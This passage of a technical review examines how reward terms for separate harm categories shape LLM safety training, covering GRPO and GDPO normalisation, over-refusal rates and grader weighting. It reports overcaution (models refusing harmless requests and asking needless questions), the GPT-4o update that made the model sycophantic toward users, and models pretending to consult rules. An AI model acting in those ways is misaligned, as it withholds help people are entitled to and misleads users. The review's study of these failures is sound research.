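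For reinforcement learning, Reflection again drew tasks from every harm category. They included single questions, longer conversations, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) and tasks with tools. The judge receives extra information for the harder kinds. For a jailbreak it gets the original harmful request behind the disguise, and for a tool task it gets the action that would be unsafe. After that, the same rule applies to every harm:

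| Request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answered | Refused or redirected |
| Harmful | Refused or redirected | Answered |

Beam's reward is therefore a single safety score pooled across categories of harm. Refusing to help with a weapon earns the same reward as refusing to write an insult. For a request about self-harm methods, a curt refusal and a supportive redirection both pass.

Safety tasks made up a fixed 5% of the training mix, with five harmful tasks for every harmless one. Harmful requests were therefore about 4.2% of the mix, and harmless requests in the safety set were about 0.8%. A model that refused everything would pass 83% of the safety tasks, compared with 17% for one that answered everything. The safety tasks on their own therefore reward caution, although other parts of the training penalise needless refusals.

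The results went in the direction this mix would suggest. During reinforcement learning, the teacher's refusal of harmful requests rose by 8.3% and its compliance with harmless ones fell by 10.5%. During distillation, harmful refusal fell by 4.4% and harmless compliance rose by 9.9%. These are relative changes. Working backwards from Beam's final scores gives approximate rates for each stage:

| Stage | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
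|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples | about 86% | about 83% |
| Reinforcement learning | about 93% | about 74% |
| Distillation (released model) | 88.9% | 81.5% |

Distillation restored most of the lost helpfulness, but Beam kept less than half of the gain in safety, possibly because it also learned from the coding and reasoning teacher. The same rise and fall occurred across Reflection's training iterations, so the pattern is unlikely to be chance. The figures don't show whether the one-to-five ratio caused the drop in compliance with harmless requests, although Mu and colleagues saw a similar drop when they raised the share of prompts that call for refusal.

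In an early version, Reflection enlarged the safety teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters, using the same data and recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Much of the published research on safety rewards uses models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, so it may overstate how much over-refusal the same reward would cause in a large model.

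*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) also describes training on safety tasks alongside mathematics, coding, search, chat and many others, all in a single stage of reinforcement learning.

### A habit that spread to other tasks

Reflection also found a side effect unrelated to harm. It had trained the safety teacher on tasks such as customer service, in which a simulated user sometimes held back information and the model had to ask for it. After this training, the model asked unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations.

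This shows how a behaviour learned in one kind of task can spread to others, though it is not evidence about reward terms for separate categories of harm. A model rewarded for asking about immediate danger in conversations about suicide might also start asking people who are only sad about a breakup.

Reflection kept the customer-service tasks and added two graders to the reward for ordinary conversation, where the questions were unwanted. One penalises unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions and self-congratulation. The other penalises withheld content, such as asking for clarification instead of answering, or refusing without good reason. Each grader produces a factor that multiplies the preference score. Together, the graders reduced the unwanted questions.

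Reflection's method for setting penalty sizes would also suit reward terms for separate harm categories. Reflection compared each type of flag with human labels and weighted it by its precision, the share of flagged cases that people agreed were faults. A flag that is often wrong gets a smaller penalty, which limits the damage from grader errors.

Reflection also used an equation from population genetics to predict which behaviours training would strengthen:

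dL/dt ≈ 2κη × g × π(1 − π)

Here π is the share of responses that show a behaviour, and L is its log-odds, the logarithm of π/(1 − π). The value g is how far the behaviour's reward is above that of the alternatives, in standard deviations within a group of responses. The constant κη describes how fast the recipe learns. A behaviour becomes more common if g is positive and less common if g is negative. Rare behaviours change slowly at first because π(1 − π) is only about 0.02 when 2% of responses show the behaviour, compared with 0.25 at 50%.

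Reflection fitted the constant on one run and used the same theory to predict how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, the correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based on the best reward in several attempts. The behaviour equation also correctly predicted whether a misbehaviour would grow or shrink under different rewards. A developer could use it before training to check whether refusals outscore answers on harmless prompts. But a leak like the follow-up questions would be harder to predict, because g describes only the prompts on which someone has measured it.

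### Adaptive Safe Context Learning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, trained models to look up safety rules when they need them, instead of memorising them. The models search a document with 107 rules in 21 categories, including violence, privacy and biosafety. The reward has five parts:

| Part | Value |
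|---|---|
| Safety (Rₛ) | 1.5 for a safe response to a harmful prompt, 0.5 for a safe response to a sensitive but harmless one, 0 for an unsafe response |
| Compliance (R꜀) | On sensitive prompts only: 1 for answering, 0 for refusing |
| Invented rules (Pₕ) | Reduces the whole reward to 0 if the model pretends to have looked up a rule |
| Faulty lookups (Pᵣ) | Subtracts 0.4 for each fault |
| Format (P𝒻) | Multiplies the reward, and penalises missing reasoning, missing answers or malformed tool calls |

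The total reward is R = Pₕ × P𝒻 × (Rₛ + R꜀ − Pᵣ). If the format is correct, a safe refusal of a harmful request earns 1.5, and so does a safe answer to a sensitive request. Refusing a sensitive request earns only 0.5, while answering it unsafely earns 1.0. This should seldom matter, because the sensitive prompts come from a collection of harmless requests that only look dangerous. But if that collection included a truly harmful prompt, training would favor answering it.

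The team used the 21 categories to organise the rules and to select a varied set of harmful prompts for the supervised examples, but not in the reward. The grader, a guard model from the Qwen3Guard family, could have supplied harm categories for the reward. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it labels a response's harm category, whether the response is unsafe, and whether it is a refusal. Adaptive Safe Context Learning uses only the safety and refusal labels.

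For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the average scores were:

| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 5.1% |
| Supervised examples | 97.2% | 15.0% |
| Supervised examples and reinforcement learning | 99.0% | 4.3% |

Training the model to imitate examples roughly tripled over-refusal, and reinforcement learning then brought it below its original level. This suggests that a direct bonus for answering can offset the caution a model has already learned. But Qwen3Guard also graded the tests, so some of the improvement may reflect the model learning what that grader accepts.

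During reinforcement learning, the models also developed a bias towards looking up rules. Responses with lookups outnumbered those without, so they had more influence on each update even when both kinds received similar rewards. The team corrected this by giving more weight to the rarer kind in each group. If six of eight responses use a lookup, the simplest version of the correction gives those six a weight of 2/3 each and the other two a weight of 2 each, so both kinds have the same total weight.

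### RUBAS for agents

Because an agent can do harm through its actions as well as its words, *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) scores four aspects of its behaviour: which tools it uses, what inputs it gives them, what it tells the user, and how helpful it is. The weights on these scores depend on whether the task is harmful, sensitive or benign.

| Aspect | Weight in harmful tasks | Weight in sensitive tasks | Weight in benign tasks |
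|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool arguments | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Each aspect gets a score from −1 to 1, based on a checklist written for that task. The reward is the weighted average of the four, with a further penalty if the model leaves its reasoning empty. Suppose an agent given a harmful task uses a forbidden tool but gives it acceptable arguments and sends the user a safe reply. Its reward is (−3.0 + 0.5 + 2.5)/6 = 0. If it had avoided the tool, its reward would have been 1.

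RUBAS also has ten risk categories, including privacy, financial harm, violence and cybersecurity. A language model uses them to write the training tasks, but the weights are the same for all ten. A checklist can still name a particular harm, as the paper's sample does by forbidding responses that match the phrase "detailed instructions for self-harm". As a text pattern, this would catch a response containing those words but miss one that gave the instructions without using them.

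On Qwen3-8B, RUBAS cut the average risk score from 52.7% to 15.9%. Using a guard model's single verdict as the reward cut it to 26.0%, and a simpler set of rules cut it to 24.2%. Those rules are based on *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards refusal or tool use according to whether a prompt is benign, sensitive or malicious. On the larger Qwen3-14B, RUBAS scored 24.8%, barely better than the rules at 26.4%. On GLM-4.7-Flash, both simpler rewards ruined the model's ability to use tools, while RUBAS preserved it. More detailed scoring therefore helped, but by very different amounts on different models.

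Loye and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-8B four times, leaving out one part of the reward each time. The safety score here is 100% minus the average risk.

| Reward | Safety | Success with ordinary tools |
|---|---|---|
| All four parts | 84.1% | 79.5% |
| Without response safety | 72.1% | Nearly unchanged |
| Without tool-use safety | 78.4% | Nearly unchanged |
| Without argument safety | 90.3% | 75.7% |
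| Without helpfulness | Slightly higher | 77.4% |

These parts are aspects of behaviour rather than harm categories, but reward terms for harm categories need the same kind of experiment. Surprisingly, removing the check on tool arguments made the model safer on the tests but less useful. Loye and colleagues think this check helps the model complete tasks reliably as well as safely.

The formula may also contribute, because it divides by the sum of the weights, so removing one part makes all the others count for more. In sensitive tasks, dropping the argument check raises the share of tool-use safety from 29% to 38%. The experiment therefore removes one term and strengthens the rest at the same time. A developer who wants to measure a single category term should keep the other terms at their original strength.

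### "Category-aware" rewards with only two categories

Some papers that refer to categories only distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. Under the "category-aware" reward in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, a response to a harmful prompt receives its safety score. A response to a benign prompt receives either its safety score or the average of its safety, usefulness and honesty scores, whichever is lower.

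Suppose a refusal of a harmless question scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for usefulness and 0.8 for honesty, while a full answer scores 0.8 on all three. The refusal would score higher on safety alone, but under the benign rule it gets 0.6 and the answer gets 0.8. In tests on Qwen3-8B, the complete recipe refused 1.2% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, compared with 7.8% without this reward. This is useful evidence about telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but it doesn't show whether self-harm and weapons should have separate penalties.

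Other recipes also split prompts into harmful and benign. *AlphaAlign* (2025) rewards refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to benign ones. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a bonus on harmful prompts when the model recognises the danger early in its reasoning.

A reward's description can also mislead by listing several harms, because the reward may not have a separate term for each. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025), which introduces a method called TARS, a moderation tool returns separate scores for topics such as harassment, hate, violence and sexual content, but training uses one safety reward for all harmful prompts. A recipe has no category terms if refusing a request for malware always gets the same reward as refusing a request for racist jokes.

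### The recipes compared

The table sorts the recipes by how they separate harms. The two recipes that give each harm its own share of the data use the harm categories to select or write prompts, but not to set the reward. Sparrow is the only recipe with a separate penalty for each harm, so most of the available evidence on side effects comes from recipes that use pooled scores.

| Treatment of harms | Recipe | What the categories do |
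|---|---|---|
| Separate penalty | Sparrow (2022) | Each rule has its own score, with equal weight |
| Separate target | Rule-based rewards (2024) | The category determines the response type |
| Separate target | LongCat-Flash (2025) | More than 40 categories lead to five response types, taught by example |
| Separate target | Safe-completion training (2025) | Each category has a written specification for safe answers |
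| Separate data share | Adaptive Safe Context Learning (2026) | 21 categories organise the rules and diversify the prompts |
| Separate data share | RUBAS (2026) | Ten categories guide the writing of tasks |
| Pooled score | Llama 2 (2023) | One safety model covers all harms |
| Pooled score | TARS (2025) | Scores for several topics feed one safety reward |
| Pooled score | Ten-question judge of Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) | Ten answers become one verdict |
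| Pooled score | Beam (2026) | Tasks come from every category, with one pass-or-fail rule |
| Pooled score | *AlphaAlign*; *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*; *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* | The only categories are harmful and harmless |
| Pooled score | *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* | Prompts are benign, sensitive or malicious |

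## What happens when several reward terms are combined?

A reward term affects training only by scoring some responses higher than others, and the size of that effect depends on the other terms. A developer can give 14 harm categories the same weight and still get a model that responds mainly to two or three of them. The experiments on this used tool calling, mathematics, coding and image captioning, with terms that measure things like correctness and length. The same arithmetic applies to harm categories, but the experiments are not evidence about them.

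### Terms on different scales

In a sum of reward terms, the one that varies most has the most influence. Suppose the helpfulness scores in a group of responses have a standard deviation of 3, because that grader uses a wide scale, and the weapons scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, because they only run from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1 on each and no correlation between them, helpfulness accounts for 9 of the 9.09 units of variance in the total, or 99%. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning written music into computer programs, warns that under GRPO, high-variance terms can dominate even when the developer meant the others to count. DeepMind avoided the problem in Sparrow by rescaling the scores before adding them. Fitting the weights to the total reward, as Mu and colleagues did, also corrects for scale.

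Conflicting terms cause a different problem. Suppose a full answer scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.30 for safety, while a refusal scores 0.2 and 0.92. The totals are 1.10 and 1.12. GRPO divides by the small spread between these totals, so the refusal is reinforced as strongly as if it had led by a whole point. A grader error of 0.03 on either answer could reverse the result. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) lists this among the causes of unstable training with summed rewards. Near-ties are probably common on sensitive prompts, where helpfulness and safety often conflict.

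### One fault, two penalties

Overlapping categories gain unintended influence when their reward terms are added. If two terms each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of ρ, their sum has a standard deviation of √(2 + 2ρ), which is 1.41 for uncorrelated terms and 2 for identical ones. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the labels for economic crime and white-collar crime have a correlation of 0.55. The sum of two reward terms with that correlation would have a standard deviation of 1.76. A developer who splits financial wrongdoing into these two categories therefore gives it more weight than a harm with a single category.

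*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* counts only the largest penalty in each group of related faults. These are the sizes:

| Group | Fault | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Proposing something clinically contraindicated | 3.0 |
| Critical | Inventing facts | 2.0 |
| Critical | Giving treatment directives before the assessment is complete | 2.0 |
| Critical | Settling on a diagnosis too early | 2.0 |
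| Adversarial | Missing a warning sign of acute harm | 2.0 |
| Adversarial | Going along with an inappropriate request | 2.0 |
| Adversarial | Leaving out a critical question | 1.5 |
| Adversarial | Rating the case as less urgent than it is | 1.5 |

The reward for an interview is

R = 3C − (largest critical penalty) − (largest adversarial penalty) − E

where C is a clinical quality score from 0 to 1, and E covers technical errors and interviews that run too long. The program then limits R to the range from −6 to 3.

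An interviewer that misses a hint of suicidal intent often also underrates the urgency of the case, because both faults come from the same oversight. Simple addition would deduct 3.5 points for the two faults, while this rule deducts 2.0. An interview with all eight faults loses 5 points instead of 16.

The drawback of the rule is that some faults add nothing to the penalty. Once an interviewer has proposed a dangerous drug, inventing facts does not increase its penalty. If it learns to judge urgency correctly but still misses the warning sign, its penalty stays at 2.0, although its clinical score may rise because that score also covers urgency. A developer who used this rule for harm categories would have to choose the groups carefully. It makes sense to group economic crime with white-collar crime. But if weapons and privacy shared a group, a response that already explained how to build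 a bomb could add someone's home address without further penalty.

On 256 simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the trained model made contraindicated proposals in 0.8% of cases, down from 6.2% before training. It missed warning signs in 6.2%, down from 10.9%, and underrated urgency in 12.9%, down from 30.5%. But the researchers report no comparison with a model trained on summed penalties, so these gains don't show that the largest-penalty rule helped.

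### How GRPO loses part of the reward

An advantage is the normalised score that GRPO gives a response: its total reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, showed what this does to a sum of several terms. Take two responses to the same prompt and two terms, each worth 0 or 1. If the first response satisfies neither term and the second satisfies one, the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second response satisfies both terms, the totals are 0 and 2. The mean is now 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, and the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. Satisfying two terms earns no more than satisfying one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of responses. The other common version gives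 −1 and +1 in both cases.)

Their remedy, also called GDPO, changes the order of the steps:

1. Normalise each term separately within the group.
2. Multiply each result by the term's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums again across the whole batch of prompts, so that the numbers do not grow as developers add terms.

The table shows the advantages after the second step, with equal weights.

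| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A response that satisfies both terms now gets +0.71 from each.

Despite the collapse, GRPO still ranks the responses within a group by their totals. For example, three responses with totals of 0, 1 and 2 get advantages of −1, 0 and +1. But GRPO loses information about how large the gaps between totals are, so a prompt on which one answer is far better than the other has no more effect on the model than a prompt on which one answer is slightly better.

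GRPO also can't distinguish responses that reach the same total in different ways. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) proved that this holds for continuous scores as well as for scores of 0 or 1 in *BalCapRL*, an Apple paper on image captions. Adding two terms with equal weights makes a point on one worth a point on the other, so whether this is a defect depends on whether the developer wants that trade-off.

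GRPO gives equal credit to responses with the same total reward, but GDPO may not. Suppose that in a group of four responses, two satisfy only the first term, one satisfies only the second, and one satisfies neither. GRPO gives the first three +0.5 each. GDPO gives +0.37 to the two that satisfy the first term and +0.63 to the one that satisfies the second, because fewer responses satisfied the second term. With harm categories, GDPO would give more credit for avoiding a harm that most of the group committed. That preference may be sensible, but the developer didn't choose it; it follows from the formula.

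Normalising each term separately does not always restore a difference lost in the total. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses that each total 1, where the first two satisfy one term and the third satisfies the other. They write that GDPO gives non-zero advantages here. Each term's advantages are non-zero, but the two sets are exact opposites, so with equal weights they add up to zero.

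### What GDPO did in experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks. In the first task, small Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one reward term for a correct call and another for the required format. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Model and method | Correct calls | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
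| 1.5 billion parameters, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion parameters, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

They also tried a simpler fix for the smaller model, in which GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. This keeps the difference between totals of 1 and 2. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as before, at 29.3%, but scored 0% on format.

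Other researchers have reproduced GDPO's advantage. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (Zheng, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tool-calling comparison on a newer version of the same test and found a much larger gap in format (97.1% against 81.0% with the smaller model). Ye and colleagues found that separate normalisation also improved captions.

In the mathematics task, one term rewarded correct answers and the other rewarded responses of at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the results on AIME, a difficult competition.

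| Model | Correct before training | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO | Too long before training | Too long, GRPO | Too long, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But all three models became less accurate than before training, even though they were rewarded for correct answers. Keeping responses short was the easier goal. The smallest model reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 of its 500 training steps, while its accuracy dropped. Safety training has a similar imbalance, because a refusal is much easier to produce than a safe and useful answer.

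Lowering the weight on length did little to fix this. Liu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. At 0.75 and 0.5, the share of AIME responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points, sometimes falling, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. A developer who halves a penalty because a model has become too cautious may therefore see no change.

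Making the easy reward depend on the hard one worked better. A response received its length bonus only if its answer was correct. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, and 12.3% of responses exceeded the length limit. Adjusting the weight on length then also had the expected effect. A safety recipe could use the same approach and give a helpfulness bonus only to responses that pass the safety check. Multiplying helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI's safe-completion training does, is a gradual version of this.

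### One violation in a group of eight

The reward terms in the experiments above vary on most prompts, but a term for a single category of harm does not, because most responses to most prompts involve no weapons, self-harm or child abuse.

Suppose one response in a group of eight violates the rule on weapons, and the penalty is 1. That response scores −1 on the weapons term and the other seven score 0, so the mean is −0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.354. Under separate normalisation, the violating response gets an advantage of −0.875 / 0.354, or −2.47, and the others get +0.35. A penalty of 10 or 0.01 would give the same advantages, because the scores and their standard deviation change by the same factor. An advantage of −2.47 is also the most extreme value that any term can produce in a group of eight.

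This is appealing for safety in one respect, because the penalty for each violation grows as violations become rarer. When half the group violates the rule, each violation gets only −0.94. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training agents for caregiving, presents this as a strength of GDPO because a safety term with little variance still influences the update.

But GDPO removes the original size of each penalty, because it normalises each term before adding them up. The penalties of 3.0 and 1.5 in the psychiatric study work because that study adds up all the terms before normalising. Under GDPO, writing those penalties into the raw scores would give the same result as writing 1 and 1. Developers therefore have to apply the weights after normalisation, as Liu and colleagues do.

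Weights don't solve the problem of grader noise. Suppose none of the eight responses involves weapons, but the grader gives seven of them a harm score of 0.02 and one a score of 0.05. That last response also gets an advantage of −2.47, the same as a response with instructions for a bomb. A lower weight on weapons would shrink the false penalty and the deserved one equally. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives a more general result for GRPO. The minimum noise in a prompt's update, measured as a squared error, is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the minimum noise.

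Normalising each term separately can erase the supportive answer's lead over the curt refusal in the earlier example. With simple addition, the supportive answer stayed ahead until the penalty weight reached 6, despite its mistaken harm score of 0.1. Suppose one supportive answer is grouped with seven curt refusals and each term is normalised separately. The supportive answer gets +2.47 for helpfulness and −2.47 for harm, while each refusal gets −0.35 and +0.35. Both totals are 0, so any weight above 1 on self-harm now puts the refusals ahead. A grader error of 0.001 would have the same effect as an error of 0.1, because normalisation removes the size of both the error and the penalty.

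One partial remedy is to increase the small constant that programs usually add to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.1, the advantage for the noisy score of 0.05 shrinks from −2.47 to −0.24, while a real violation still gets −1.93. Another partial remedy is to convert each harm score to yes or no before normalising, so that scores of 0.02 and 0.05 both become "no". The supportive answer would then keep its lead unless its harm score crossed the threshold.

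### Terms that are nearly satisfied

During training, some terms approach their maximum before others. *SAW* (2026) recorded this in tool calling, where the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward was still changing. A term that has almost reached its maximum can still strongly influence training, because even one failure in a group produces a large advantage.

Researchers disagree about what to do with such terms. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce their influence by multiplying each term's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the term's average score as a fraction of its possible range and γ sets how strong the discount is. With γ = 1, a term at 95% of its maximum keeps 5% of its weight, and a term at 40% keeps 60%. On mathematics problems, this method gave more correct answers than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, although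 each setting had only one training run.

The discount could be risky for a safety term. A safe but unhelpful response might have a weighted advantage of +1.5 for safety and −1.0 for helpfulness. Training encourages it, because the total is +0.5. If safety is at 95% of its maximum and helpfulness at 40%, a discount with γ = 1 turns the total into 0.075 − 0.6, or about −0.53, and training discourages the response. Any γ above about 0.16 is enough to cause this reversal, according to the paper's formula. The reversal might be welcome if the response was a needless refusal, but not if the request was dangerous. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method also has no constraint to preserve what the model has already learned.

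Zheng and colleagues go in the other direction and give more weight to terms that rarely make a difference. They point out that a term has an effect only in groups where some responses satisfy it and others do not. If each response satisfies a yes-or-no term with probability p, the share of such groups is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where G is the number of responses in a group. For groups of eight:

| Responses with the harm | Groups in which the term has an effect |
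|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

Under GDPO, then, a rare harm has a very strong effect in a few groups and none in the rest. Zheng and colleagues measure a term's total effect on a batch by adding up its squared advantages, and this total is proportional to the share of groups in the table. To make the totals more equal, they multiply each term by the square root of the ratio of the highest share among the terms to its own share, up to a cap. On the tool-calling task, their models reached a format score of 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps, compared with 19 for GDPO and 34 for GRPO. Using 32 responses per prompt instead of eight would also help, because a harm that occurs in 1% of responses would then have an effect in 28% of groups.

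These two methods weight a rare harm very differently. If a harm appears in 1% of responses and half the responses satisfy a helpfulness term, Wang, Chen and colleagues' rule, with γ = 1, multiplies the harm term's weight relative to the helpfulness term by 0.02. Zheng and colleagues' rule multiplies it by about 3.6 if the cap allows, roughly 180 times as much. Neither group tested its method on safety. Discounting makes sense for a format rule, where the last 1% of failures hardly matters, but a term for a severe harm is meant to prevent those failures. Zheng and colleagues' method therefore looks like the better starting point if the grader is reliable. If it isn't, the method would also amplify false alarms.

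### Weighting rules by the entropy of their ratings

Developers could also base the weights on how reliable each rule is. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with entropy, a measure of how evenly a rule's ratings spread over the possible values. Entropy is 0 when a rule gives every response the same rating and highest when all ratings are equally common.

The researchers took ten safety rules, on subjects such as privacy, hate speech and violence, and had a language model rate responses from 0 to 1 on each. The responses came from about 70,000 pairs in which people had marked the better one. For each rule, they calculated the entropy of the ratings and their accuracy, meaning how often the better response was rated higher. Rules with higher entropy were less accurate. The correlation was −0.84 on one dataset, −0.96 on another (a processed version of PKU-SafeRLHF), and −0.93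 on the two combined. With 20 rules and a smaller rating model, it was −0.89.

ENCORE therefore sets each rule's weight in proportion to

exp(−entropy / temperature)

and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. The temperature controls how strongly the method favors low entropy, and the default is 2. A rule with an entropy of 1 then gets about 2.7 times the weight of a rule with an entropy of 3.

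This logic has a gap, because a rule that rarely flags a response also has low entropy. If a rule against child abuse flags 1% of responses, its entropy is about 0.06, compared with 0.69 for a rule that flags half of them. ENCORE therefore gives the first rule about 1.4 times as much weight as the second. Yet if the flags fall at random, the first rule rates the two responses differently in only 2% of pairs, compared with 50% for the second. In the remaining 98% of pairs, the first rule gives both responses the same rating, so it doesn't help identify the better one.

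A rule with high entropy can still be useful. If a rule rates the better response in every pair 1 and the worse one 0, its accuracy is 100%, but half of its ratings are 1 and half are 0, which is the highest possible entropy for a two-valued rating. Li and colleagues support their method with a theorem that a high-entropy rule would receive almost no weight if a program learned the weights from the data. But they assume in the proof that such a rule does not rate better responses higher than worse ones, which is false for the rule in this example.

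*Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy* (2025), a longer version of the paper, briefly argues that a capable model would rarely produce constant ratings, and that they might reflect justified confidence that every response follows the rule. That may be true, but such a rule still can't help choose between two responses. A completely constant rule does little harm, because it adds the same amount to every response and leaves the ranking unchanged. The trouble comes from rules that fire rarely, because their few flags get a high weight whether or not they are correct.

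The strong correlations probably reflect the researchers' choice of ten broad rules and of responses from datasets full of violations. A rule's entropy also depends on the prompts. If a developer added many prompts about weapons, the ratings on a weapons rule would probably become more varied, and ENCORE would lower that rule's weight even though weapons would be no less dangerous.

Li and colleagues tested the method only as a grader. They scored it on the safety part of RewardBench, a test of whether a grader prefers the better of two responses:

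| Grader, all with about 8 billion parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One pooled score | 82.7% |
| Ten rules, random weights | 84.2% |
| Ten rules, equal weights | 85.5% |
| Ten rules, weights from a trained network | 86.0% |
| Ten rules, ENCORE | 88.5% |

Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from one of the test's five tasks, Do Not Answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. Accuracy on each of the other four changed by no more than two percentage points. On a second base model, equal weights reached 77.7%, below the 79.3% from a pooled score, while ENCORE reached 83.1%. Splitting safety into ten rules did not reliably improve the grader unless the weights were good.

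Neither version of the paper reports training a language model with these weights, so the results don't show whether ENCORE would make a model safer or what side effects it would have. A rule that was accurate on existing responses may still be easy to exploit during training.

### How a new term weakens the old ones

Adding a term also reduces the influence of the terms already there. Under GDPO, the sum of K unrelated terms with equal weights has a standard deviation of √K, and the final normalisation divides by roughly that amount. This multiplies the helpfulness term by 0.71 when there is one harm term and by 0.26 when there are 14, assuming that every term varies on every prompt. Most category terms don't, so the reduction would be smaller on ordinary prompts and largest on those that touch several categories.

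Zheng and colleagues measured the effect in tool calling by adding a third reward, for reasoning in at most 16 words, to GDPO's two. The smaller model's average format compliance fell from 97.1% to 94.4%, and its compliance in multi-turn conversations fell from 91.4% to 83.2%. With the version of their own weighting method that treats positive and negative advantages alike, average compliance fell by only 0.1 points.

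In the coding experiments by Liu and colleagues, adding a reward term hurt performance on the existing goals less consistently. They added a reward for code that runs without errors to rewards for passing tests and staying short. With GDPO, the error rate on one benchmark, Codecontests, fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, but the share of tests passed fell on all four benchmarks, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. With GRPO, the share of tests passed rose on three of the four. A new term can therefore improve performance on an existing goal when the two goals overlap, as running without errors and passing tests do.

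Something similar happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

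OpenAI released the update after its automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy. It finished the release on April 25, changed the system prompt late on April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. The rollback took about 24 hours.

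The new signal in this episode measured whether users liked an answer, not a category of harm, and the behaviour that got worse was not a listed harm with its own penalty. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it published neither the weights nor a test with the new signal removed. Still, OpenAI itself blames added reward signals for weakening an existing one in a deployed model. A developer who adds a category term could miss the same kind of change, because a test for the new category would not detect a behaviour that an older term had been holding back.

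## Is a separate limit for each category better than a weight?

A developer can set a limit on how much of each harm is acceptable and let the training program find the weight. A limit such as "at most 1% of answers about weapons may give usable help" is easier to defend than a weight of 7. Limits work well for harms common enough to measure during training, but much less well for rare ones.

### How Safe RLHF finds its own weight

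The method comes from Safe RLHF, for which Dai and colleagues trained a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm. To make zero the boundary between harmless and harmful, they imagined a borderline response with a cost of exactly 0 and trained the cost model to rank harmful responses above it and harmless ones below it. A cost of 2 then means a probability of about 88% that the response is harmful. This single cost covers all 14 harm categories.

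Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of at most 0 for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average instead:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0.

The developer sets d, and a larger d demands a lower average cost. The Lagrangian method, a standard way of handling limits in optimisation, turns the problem into a single score:

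average helpfulness − λ × (average cost + d).

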